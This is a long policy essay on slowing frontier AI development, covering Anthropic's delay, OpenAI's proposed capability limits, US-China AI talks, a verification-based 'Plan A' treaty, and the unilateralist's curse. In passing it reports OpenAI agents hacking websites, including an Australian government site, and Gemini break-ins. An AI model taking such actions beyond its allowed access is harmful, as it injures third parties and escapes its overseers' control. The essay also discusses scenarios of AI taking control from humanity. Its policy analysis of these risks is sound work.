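| Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, paused general release of new frontier models, and moved dozens of staff to safety work | To extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January, and to move over 100 more staff | A law with mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, a wait before new models help build their successors, and power to block unsafe models |
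| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | To publish a measure of its models' ability over time, and never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control | Common limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before anyone goes beyond them |

Anthropic delayed its next model, though no accident had prompted it to. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic also adopted a rule against using a new frontier model in its first 14 days for research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt.

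Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check the delay, because Anthropic alone knew the original November date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in a 26 October filing that it was delaying the model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, as Tech Trenches accepts. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates and check which projects used a new model during the 14 days, if Anthropic let them see the records and publish their findings.

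The law Amodei wants would make some of these practices compulsory for every frontier developer. They would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he would rather set limits on capability than on computing power, and that he would let a qualified agency choose the limits and doesn't propose figures. The same article says he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them if Congress does nothing.

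OpenAI would base its limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

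Perplexity is hard to compare between developers. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two halves and gives each 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability, since $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$, but their perplexities are 16 and 4. A regulator could correct for this by measuring every model per letter. Perplexity also misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, which would be harder to correct for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged both the difficulty of comparison and this omission, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its published scores on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

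The companies differ most on who should decide. Amodei wants legislators and regulators to have the final say. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but its essay relies on standards shared by the developers. The essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. This apparently leaves OpenAI to judge for itself whether it is about to give up human control, which makes its promise never to do so hard to test.

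### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. How much the delay slows AI as a whole depends on how far behind the nearest rival is.

Suppose the leader would reach a certain level of capability on 1 March, and its nearest rival would reach it after a further time $L$. If the leader delays by $D$ and the rival keeps its pace, the world reaches that level when the first of them gets there. The frontier therefore slows by

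$$\min(D, L).$$

If a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay slows the frontier by six weeks and leaves the developer still more than two weeks ahead. If the developer is only one month ahead, the same delay slows the frontier by only a month, because the rival gets there after a month, and the developer ends up almost two weeks behind. Extending the delay to a year wouldn't slow the frontier any further.

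Each delay uses up part of a leading developer's lead. If a developer with a two-month lead delays for six weeks this winter, a second six-week delay next spring would slow the frontier by less than three weeks, unless the developer had pulled ahead again. Amodei applied the same limit to countries in September, warning that democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China before Chinese projects pulled ahead.

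The formula may overstate the effect of Anthropic's delay. Starting training six weeks later doesn't necessarily delay the finished model by six weeks, because researchers can use the time to improve their data and methods. But the delay could set Anthropic back more than six weeks, since it is moving some of its senior technical leaders from building more capable models to making them safe.

Rivals may also change their pace. If the nearest rival loses an extra time $R$ because it follows the leader's example, the slowdown becomes

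$$\min(D, L+R).$$

When the rival speeds up instead, $R$ is negative. For a six-week delay, with invented changes of three weeks in either direction, the frontier slows by the following amounts:

| Nearest rival's response | Four-week lead | Eight-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Slows by three weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Keeps its pace | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Speeds up by three weeks | 1 week | 5 weeks |

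If the leader pauses for six weeks, a rival four weeks behind would need to delay by only two weeks for the pause to be fully effective. But if that rival gained five weeks by moving staff from safety to capability research, AI would advance a week sooner than if the leader had never paused. When the lead is small, the effect of a pause depends heavily on what one competitor does, and the leader can't observe that competitor's plans.

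Anthropic's 14-day rule would slow it by much less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research $s$ times as fast, a wait of $W$ days costs

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress at the faster speed. If the new model speeds research up by a quarter, the 14-day wait costs about three days, and the 90-day wait that Amodei wants from Congress costs 18. If it doubles the speed, they cost seven and 45. A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research and a large effect when it contributes a great deal. That makes it a fairly good speed limit for AI that improves itself, although Anthropic's version is too short to slow such a process very much.

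### Will rivals follow?

Rodriguez thinks developers can't solve this problem on their own. Every week one of them waits, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. All of them may prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down first. OpenAI similarly complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

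The events of 2026 mostly support this view, though they don't prove that setting an example is useless. Within a day, OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators. Evaluators may learn secrets, but admitting them didn't require OpenAI to give up its place in the race. OpenAI's longer pauses followed its own accidents, and there is little sign that it paused because Anthropic had held back Mythos. Google has not announced a delay to match Anthropic's, but the six weeks are not over, so it is too early to know whether anyone will.

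Developers therefore seem willing to copy a practice that improves their reputation, helps them recruit or reduces a risk to themselves, but they are much less likely to copy one that lets a competitor overtake them. Amodei accepts that self-regulation by large technology companies can't be the whole solution, and his call for a law follows from this. If a law applied to every American frontier developer, none would have to worry that slowing down would let a domestic rival overtake it. The limit on how far they could slow down would then be their lead over China, which is much longer than their leads over each other.

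### Slowing down at home with China behind

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that competition from China limits a US slowdown less than it seems to. The group, which forecasts AI development, estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from distilling American models and adopting American methods, and a pause would leave them with less to copy.

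In the formula, $L$ is therefore four to eight months, and $R$ adds another four to eight. China would make only four to eight months of its normal progress during the year, so the United States could pause for the entire year before losing its lead. This result depends on a rough estimate of how much Chinese developers rely on copying, which nobody has been able to test. It also assumes that all American developers pause. If Anthropic alone stopped, Chinese companies could keep learning from OpenAI and Google.

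Security is another reason to slow down. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined government, so if they rush to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost immediately. A company that uses the pause to make theft harder could end up with a larger effective lead. Anthropic's delay is partly meant to do this. China might also slow down for its own safety, but AI Futures Project doesn't rely on that. If Chinese developers threatened to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

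Supporters of faster development draw the opposite conclusion, since any slowdown gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was similarly reconsidering in September. If Chinese developers find better methods of their own, $R$ could be close to zero, and the United States might not learn this until it had lost its lead. The US government would have to measure both countries' models often enough to notice before then.

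AI Futures Project sets out four ways to slow American development by law:

1. Developers would temporarily stop improving their frontier models.
2. They would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on serving customers, perhaps 70%, and another share on safety research, perhaps 25%. This would leave 5% for making models more capable.
3. They could use AI for research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
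4. They would have to keep the risk of catastrophe below a fixed level, which independent assessors would estimate.

Under its 14-day rule, Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and much research improves both safety and capability. AI Futures Project's proposal for safety research addresses this weakness by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the computing power they set aside for safety. A company could still use that computing power for capability research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor.

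AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk, if governments can make it work, because this would reward a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. In the group's illustrative example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity. The group thinks careful domestic limits might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each would be allowed roughly a 1% risk per month. Most people would consider a 40% chance of losing control unacceptable, and the group itself wants domestic limits to lead to an international agreement, which could provide years or decades of extra time instead of one year.

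### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. In October 2025, when he was the White House's chief adviser on AI, he accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". After Amodei's September essay, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were seeking regulatory capture again or trying to influence the coming elections.

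Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes the same charge against the November proposal. He says that rules for companies with armies of lawyers let those companies write them and then shut others out. Amodei would apply his law only to frontier developers, which would spare most start-ups but still burden a small company trying to reach the frontier.

One reply to Sacks is that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges from long experience of corporate claims that Clark and Amodei aren't faking their fears. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agrees that the company's employees are sincere, but considers Anthropic hypocritical for building AI anyway, because its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. Sincerity only partly answers Sacks, because people who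 honestly fear AI can still design rules that happen to favour their employer, and may find it hard to notice.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a better reply, since it does some of what Sacks demanded. The sacrifice was modest, and its effect on the share price is unclear because index funds had to buy the shares on the day of the essay, when they rose by almost 16%. The October filing at least shows that Anthropic had chosen to delay before it published the November essay and before it sold shares to the public.

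A law that made every frontier developer wait would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, because the developers' ranking would stay roughly the same. Critics can say that Anthropic is asking the state to protect its position. Supporters can answer that any developer that truly wanted to slow AI down would ask for such a law, because acting alone achieves so little. Both descriptions fit Anthropic's behaviour, so the details of the law matter more than the company's motives.

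Some of those details count against Anthropic. A draft bill it had promoted in Congress leaked in October. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after critics could read the full text, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the wording about state rules.

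In November Amodei took a stricter position. He wrote that federal law should generally set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. These terms would make the law less useful to a company seeking protection. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have asked for less in private than in public. Congress will learn which explanation is right if the company campaigns for the November version.

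Le Pogam's stronger objection is that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off. A government could use that power to punish a company it disliked or excuse one it favoured. AI Futures Project thinks this danger is greatest when assessors have to judge how risky a company is, because bias in their judgement is hard to prove. Favouritism would be harder to hide under a rule that gave every company the same limit on computing power for research.

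## China, the United States and rules by agreement

A law can slow American AI developers only as much as their lead over China allows. Slowing them further would require an agreement with China. Both governments say they want to reduce the risks of AI together, but each presents itself as the natural leader. China has proposed a new international organisation in Shanghai, while the United States wants to lead without any global rules.

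### China's offer to other countries

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and supports open-source cooperation, safety testing and help for developing countries. President Xi Jinping first promoted the organisation personally that autumn, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

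Twenty-nine countries, about 15% of the United Nations' 193 members, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. They include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says WAICO will be independent, uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and try to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The report, from China's state news agency, mentions no voting rules, no power to inspect or penalise anyone and no date for the agreement to take effect. Countries normally have to ratify such an agreement after signing it.

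Xi made the case for it the next day in a speech in Shanghai. He said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo by one country, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran (2026) reports. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI or putting one country's security above everyone else's. These remarks appeared to be aimed at the American chip controls, which he did not name.

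Xi later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform to the BRICS group of emerging economies at its summit in New Delhi. For poorer countries, open models may be the most valuable part of China's offer. A government that downloads a model can run it on its own computers and adapt it to local languages. China can't take the model back, whereas an American company can cut off a customer who uses its closed model over the internet. But a country still needs chips to run an open model.

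Some of China's statements also concern catastrophic risks. Xi has called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements like these. They matter to MIRI because its own draft agreement needs China's support. Given these statements, a Chinese negotiator could support limits on dangerous AI without contradicting Xi, but it remains unclear what China would give up to get those limits.

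### China's own conduct

China regulates AI at home much more strictly than the United States does. Since 2023 it has required chatbots and similar services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the government censors what they can say about politics. China therefore has more experience than the United States in making AI developers obey binding rules. But many of those rules protect the Communist Party from criticism, which is not what most people want when they ask for human control of AI.

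Chinese companies such as Hikvision and Huawei have also sold surveillance technology to foreign governments. A government may welcome this technology even if the people it watches do not. WAICO can satisfy every member government without giving their citizens a say.

China also uses chokepoints, including rare earths, gallium, germanium and antimony. It has only suspended its ban on selling the last three to the United States. That suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures against new American chip rules. Xi's objection to withholding technology on national security grounds is less convincing because China withholds minerals.

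China's 2017 national AI plan also set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China can pursue that goal and still share its models generously, but like the United States, it is asking others to trust a competitor to help set the rules.

### American leadership without global rules

At the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said the United States was proud to lead it. He described the technology as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people must manage carefully.

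Trump bases his claim to benefit everyone on growth. He said AI was bringing prosperity to people around the world, and he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). If both claims are true, global rules would make the world poorer and China stronger. But he offered the other leaders no way to object if an American model harmed their citizens, which had already happened when OpenAI's agents hacked websites, including one belonging to the Australian government.

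The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", because superintelligence might be "too super". He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails at all.

The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Trump seems to object to rules made by an international body in which the United States is one member among many, but not to a bargain with the one country he regards as a serious rival. That makes an agreement more likely, but it also raises the chance that two governments will write the agreement for everyone.

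### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls the Lima agreement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

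Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

China then appeared to set a condition. On 30 August a social media account linked to its state broadcaster said there could be no "substantive" discussions until the United States proved that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The White House accord that American companies signed a month later is voluntary, so it hardly meets this demand. China went ahead with the dialogue anyway, which suggests either that it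 dropped the condition or that it doesn't yet consider the talks substantive.

After the leaders met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference in names is harmless, but neither side defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other.

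On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

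The Shenzhen meeting produced one fairly specific result. In an interview described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A general who approves an operation and then lets AI choose every target would satisfy the narrower version but perhaps not the broader one.

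China's published account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Xinhua, Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not published an account by the time Trump returned home. Without an agreed text, either government can later say it promised less than the other believed.

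It is also impossible to tell whether the incident channel works. The leaders were supposed to settle its details in Shenzhen, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The accounts of the meeting by Bessent, Trump and Xinhua don't include either detail.

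To report an accident through the channel, the American government would have to learn of it from a developer, decide that it was serious, and then admit it to a rival. The first step may be the least reliable, since Google disclosed its Gemini break-ins only after a newspaper asked. A law requiring American developers to report serious incidents quickly, as the EU does, would probably make the channel more useful than another summit would.

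Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the regular talks between the two countries' armed forces on safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if officials meet on a fixed schedule and keep to a narrow subject, and if both sides benefit. Regular talks seem a better model than an untested hotline. They would also depend less on the two leaders getting along, which matters because Trump has two years left in office. The next chance to settle the details is in December, when he and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

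### What other countries can bargain with

About four in five people live outside the United States and China. Some of their governments have real influence because the two powers need something from them.

South Korea's influence comes from its factories. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, so the United States would struggle to build AI data centres without these two companies. Singapore has almost no comparable factories, but it hosts companies that buy American chips, and American officials need its help to trace those chips. India has one of the world's largest populations of AI users. American and Chinese developers both want those users, so India can ask either for better terms.

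All three signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. India had also hosted the BRICS summit at which Xi offered his alternative, and it prefers flexible rules to strict, uniform ones. Engaging with both sides looks like a sensible way to keep both suppliers interested. India also launched a national programme in 2024 to build its own computing power, models and skills, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, then about $1.25 billion. That won't make it independent, since the largest American companies spend more than that every week. But even modest local capacity makes a threat to switch suppliers more believable.

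Countries can gain only so much by working with both China and the United States. Indonesia became a founding member of WAICO in July, but the American rule of November still restricts its access to advanced chips. South Korea could threaten to withhold something the United States needs, but Indonesia would find that much harder. Countries with neither scarce technology nor a large market have the least to bargain with, and they include most of the poorest.

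Those countries could gain more from rules that cover everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO ceremony and told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At APEC, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said international frameworks were overdue.

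The British prime minister has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which in principle is close to what Trump and Xi say they accept. Britain has unusual expertise to contribute, since its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it can't make either power sign. The most obvious obstacle is Trump's objection to "globalist regulation". A pact would probably have to begin with a promise the two powers have already made, such as human involvement in military decisions, and be open to other countries. Those countries could then hold both powers to the text, although they would have had little part in writing it.

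### The steps of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail how a much more ambitious agreement might work. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal under which each country could take the time it needs to make AI safe without worrying that the other would cut corners and race ahead.

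In the scenario, events run roughly as follows:

1. American developers become more open about the AI they use internally, where AI could begin to improve itself without outsiders noticing.
2. AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 presidential election, as people worry about their jobs and about losing control.
3. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They share information about their research so that each can check that the other is keeping to safe limits.
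4. AI advances quickly in the early 2030s, but only up to the level of the best human experts.
5. Around 2035 the two countries stop there. Researchers spend about five years learning how to make more powerful AI safe.
6. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

Plan A would therefore allow far more capable AI than MIRI's draft agreement would. This should make it more acceptable to governments that want the economic benefits. It also means relying on AI as capable as the best human experts while researchers are still learning to control it.

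*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal for an agreement under which each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results. There would be no single world regulator. The agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

Verification would depend mainly on counting chips. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) sets a target of tracking 98.5% of chips at audited sites. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For a $50 billion data centre, that is $50 million to $500 million, which is small compared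 with the cost of the chips.

To enforce the agreement, each side would stand to lose the computing power it had built since signing if the agreement collapsed. Each side could give its rival a switch that disables its new chips. It could also build its new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. The rival could then destroy them without attacking the other's territory, and ideally without killing anyone.

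This deals with one of the main weaknesses of the Baruch Plan, which would have let the United States leave partway through and keep its bombs. Under Plan A, neither side could use the agreement to build up an enormous stock of chips and then leave with it. But even if the chips were destroyed, a country could leave with better methods learned from using them, and perhaps with copies of its latest models, so the situation after a collapse would still be more dangerous than in 2029.

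The third-country option also conflicts with current American policy. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Mongolia and Canada might also have doubts, since they would be agreeing to host data centres that a great power was allowed to destroy.

### Would an agreement come in time?

Governments have moved slowly so far. The United States and China promised in May 2026 to talk, and took six months to produce a broad statement about human involvement in military decisions. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in six months ($2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$). In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no agreement, so a deal signed in 2029 would come about a year before that.

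The verification technology would take another one to two years to develop. If engineers started only after the signing, they might finish in 2031, after superintelligence arrives in the scenario. If the work takes two years, they would have to begin by 2027 to have everything ready by 2029. Either government could pay for the research now, without a treaty, and the two could test equipment on a single data centre while diplomats negotiated the rest.

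The slowness of negotiation is therefore a strong argument against waiting for the full agreement before acting, but a weaker argument against seeking one. The domestic slowdown that AI Futures Project also recommends could give negotiators up to a year. Acting unilaterally isn't necessarily faster, since a coalition that wanted a 24-month lead would first have to build that lead.

### Could someone cheat in secret?

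The proposal's supporters say that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the legal ones. That is plausible while the legal projects are advancing, but the pause would stop them, so a secret project would only have to pass the level they had reached.

A rough calculation shows how long this might take. Suppose legal developers stop at a level that needs $R$ times as much computing power as the secret project has. Better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of $h$ each year. If the secret project gains no more chips, it reaches the legal level after

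$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln h}$$

years. At worst, one cheater would control all 1.5% of the chips that inspectors don't track. If the largest legal project used all the rest, $R$ would be about 66. If it used only a tenth of the rest, $R$ would be about 6.6. The estimate in MIRI's draft agreement gives $h=3$ at the normal pace. Half that pace means that the same improvement takes twice as long.

| Secret project's computing power | Methods improve at the normal pace | Methods improve at half the pace |
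|---|---|---|
| 1/66 of the legal project's | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 1/6.6 of the legal project's | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

A secret project could therefore catch up during a five-year pause in three of the four cases. The table probably overstates how easy cheating would be, because the untracked chips would be spread among many owners and a small hidden team would improve its methods more slowly than an entire industry. But the calculation shows that tracking 98.5% of chips isn't enough on its own. Inspectors would also have to look for missing researchers, unexplained electricity use and secret advances in methods. Sharing research helps them do this, though it also gives a cheater better methods to copy.

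Friedman objects more broadly, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that the verification would still depend on trust. Supporters call it "trustless", meaning that neither side has to take the other's word. Friedman argues that governments would still have to trust the first declaration of how many chips each side has, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, a point also conceded in the plan's own assessment of verification.

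He is right that "trustless" promises too much, but arms control can work with imperfect verification as long as inspectors have a good enough chance of catching a violation before it changes the balance of power. Leakage is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement would risk exposing sensitive information and would give up the American lead. Inspectors might be able to confirm how many chips a data centre uses without seeing the models on them, but checking what researchers have discovered requires much more access.

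Friedman also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. Plan A addresses this by destroying the new chips, so that a country gains less by leaving. That may be enough to keep in a government that fears losing control of AI. But a government that comes to believe it has solved the safety problem might accept the loss of the new chips and leave anyway, especially if its scientists had found a way to build superintelligence with the chips it already had.

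### Two powers deciding for everyone

Plan A would begin with the consent of China and the United States, whose governments together represent about a fifth of humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls their joint regulation of AI the linchpin of the plan. The countries joining later would mainly be those with AI programmes or a role in making chips. South Korea and the Netherlands could expect to be included, but apparently not Laos or Kenya, which would face the same danger if the agreement failed.

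The two governments could also use their agreement to protect their lead. Rules against new frontier projects would reduce the risk of an accident but also prevent anyone else from catching up. When the pause ended in 2040, American and Chinese companies would presumably still be ahead, and their governments would decide when superintelligence was safe enough to build.

Supporters can answer that the United States and China already make most of these decisions, without an agreement and with less caution. If the two could stop a catastrophe in 2030, it would be hard to justify waiting for 193 countries to approve the text. That is a good reason to let them sign first, but not to deny others a vote on ending the pause, since there would be about ten years to arrange one.

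A fairer version could give countries without AI companies a share of the benefits from the start, let them appoint some of the inspectors, and require their approval before anyone built superintelligence. WAICO includes developing countries, but the United States is unlikely to trust an organisation in Shanghai that China founded. The United Nations would be more acceptable to most other countries, though its Security Council would again give both powers a veto. Trump would probably call any of these arrangements globalist regulation.

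## What allies' consent and competence add

A leader that wants to set AI rules for the world has three separate reasons to seek agreement first. Others may notice that it is making a mistake. It may need their help to carry out the plan. It may also owe a say to the people its rules will affect. Each reason points to different people:

| Reason for seeking agreement | Whom to ask | What the agreement has to be |
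|---|---|---|
| Correcting error | People who judge well and form their own view | Honest |
| Securing cooperation | Whoever has something the plan needs | Reliable |
| Giving people their due | Everyone the rule will seriously affect | Free, with a real option to refuse |

Unlike the Netherlands, Kenya can't help with a chip embargo, but both countries would have to live with superintelligence. A leader whose allies have promised to help may therefore have learned little about whether its plan is wise, and may not have asked most of the people it will affect.

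### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, a problem among people who only want to do good. If any one of them can take a step alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, so the group takes too many harmful steps. Auctions have a similar problem. When nobody knows exactly what an item is worth, the winner is often the person who overestimated it most.

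Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of five actors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

$$1-0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

None of the five has to be selfish, reckless or biased towards action. Ordinary errors are enough.

Bostrom and colleagues' own model explains where such a figure might come from. Each of $N$ actors estimates the act's true value $V$ with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If $F(x)$ is the chance that an error is no greater than $x$, the chance that somebody takes a harmful act is

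$$1-F(-V)^N.$$

If actors' errors are normally distributed and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a single actor goes wrong about 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about 50% of the time. If the harm is twice as large, at least one of five actors goes wrong only about 11% of the time. The curse is therefore stronger when the harm is modest compared with people's typical errors than when an act is obviously terrible, and errors about technology that nobody has built yet are likely to be large.

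One historical example from Bostrom and colleagues involves fear of a rival. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He told nobody at first, and other physicists who saw the same possibility may have kept quiet too. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

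The model assumes that an act has the same value whoever performs it, but AI developers may not believe this. A developer that plans to shut down its rivals probably thinks the act would be good if it did it but terrible if they did. If five developers all think this way, each has an extra reason to act before the others, so the danger is probably greater than in the model.

### Vetoes have the same problem

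Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken actor can block a good act. If each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good act, a unanimity rule blocks it with the same probability, 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, whose permanent members often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. A voluntary slowdown in AI has this weakness too, because one developer that wrongly considers it unnecessary can undermine it.

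Rules between these extremes do much better. With the same independent 10% error rate, the results are:

| Actors who must agree | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring even one additional supporter cuts the risk of a harmful act by about four fifths and almost never blocks a good one. This is a strong argument against acting alone, and no one has to wait for universal agreement.

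### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who can act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest way to achieve this is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, but sharing takes time and the information can be dangerous. Sharing is also impossible for a developer that plans to disable its rivals in secret, because it can't ask them to check its reasoning.

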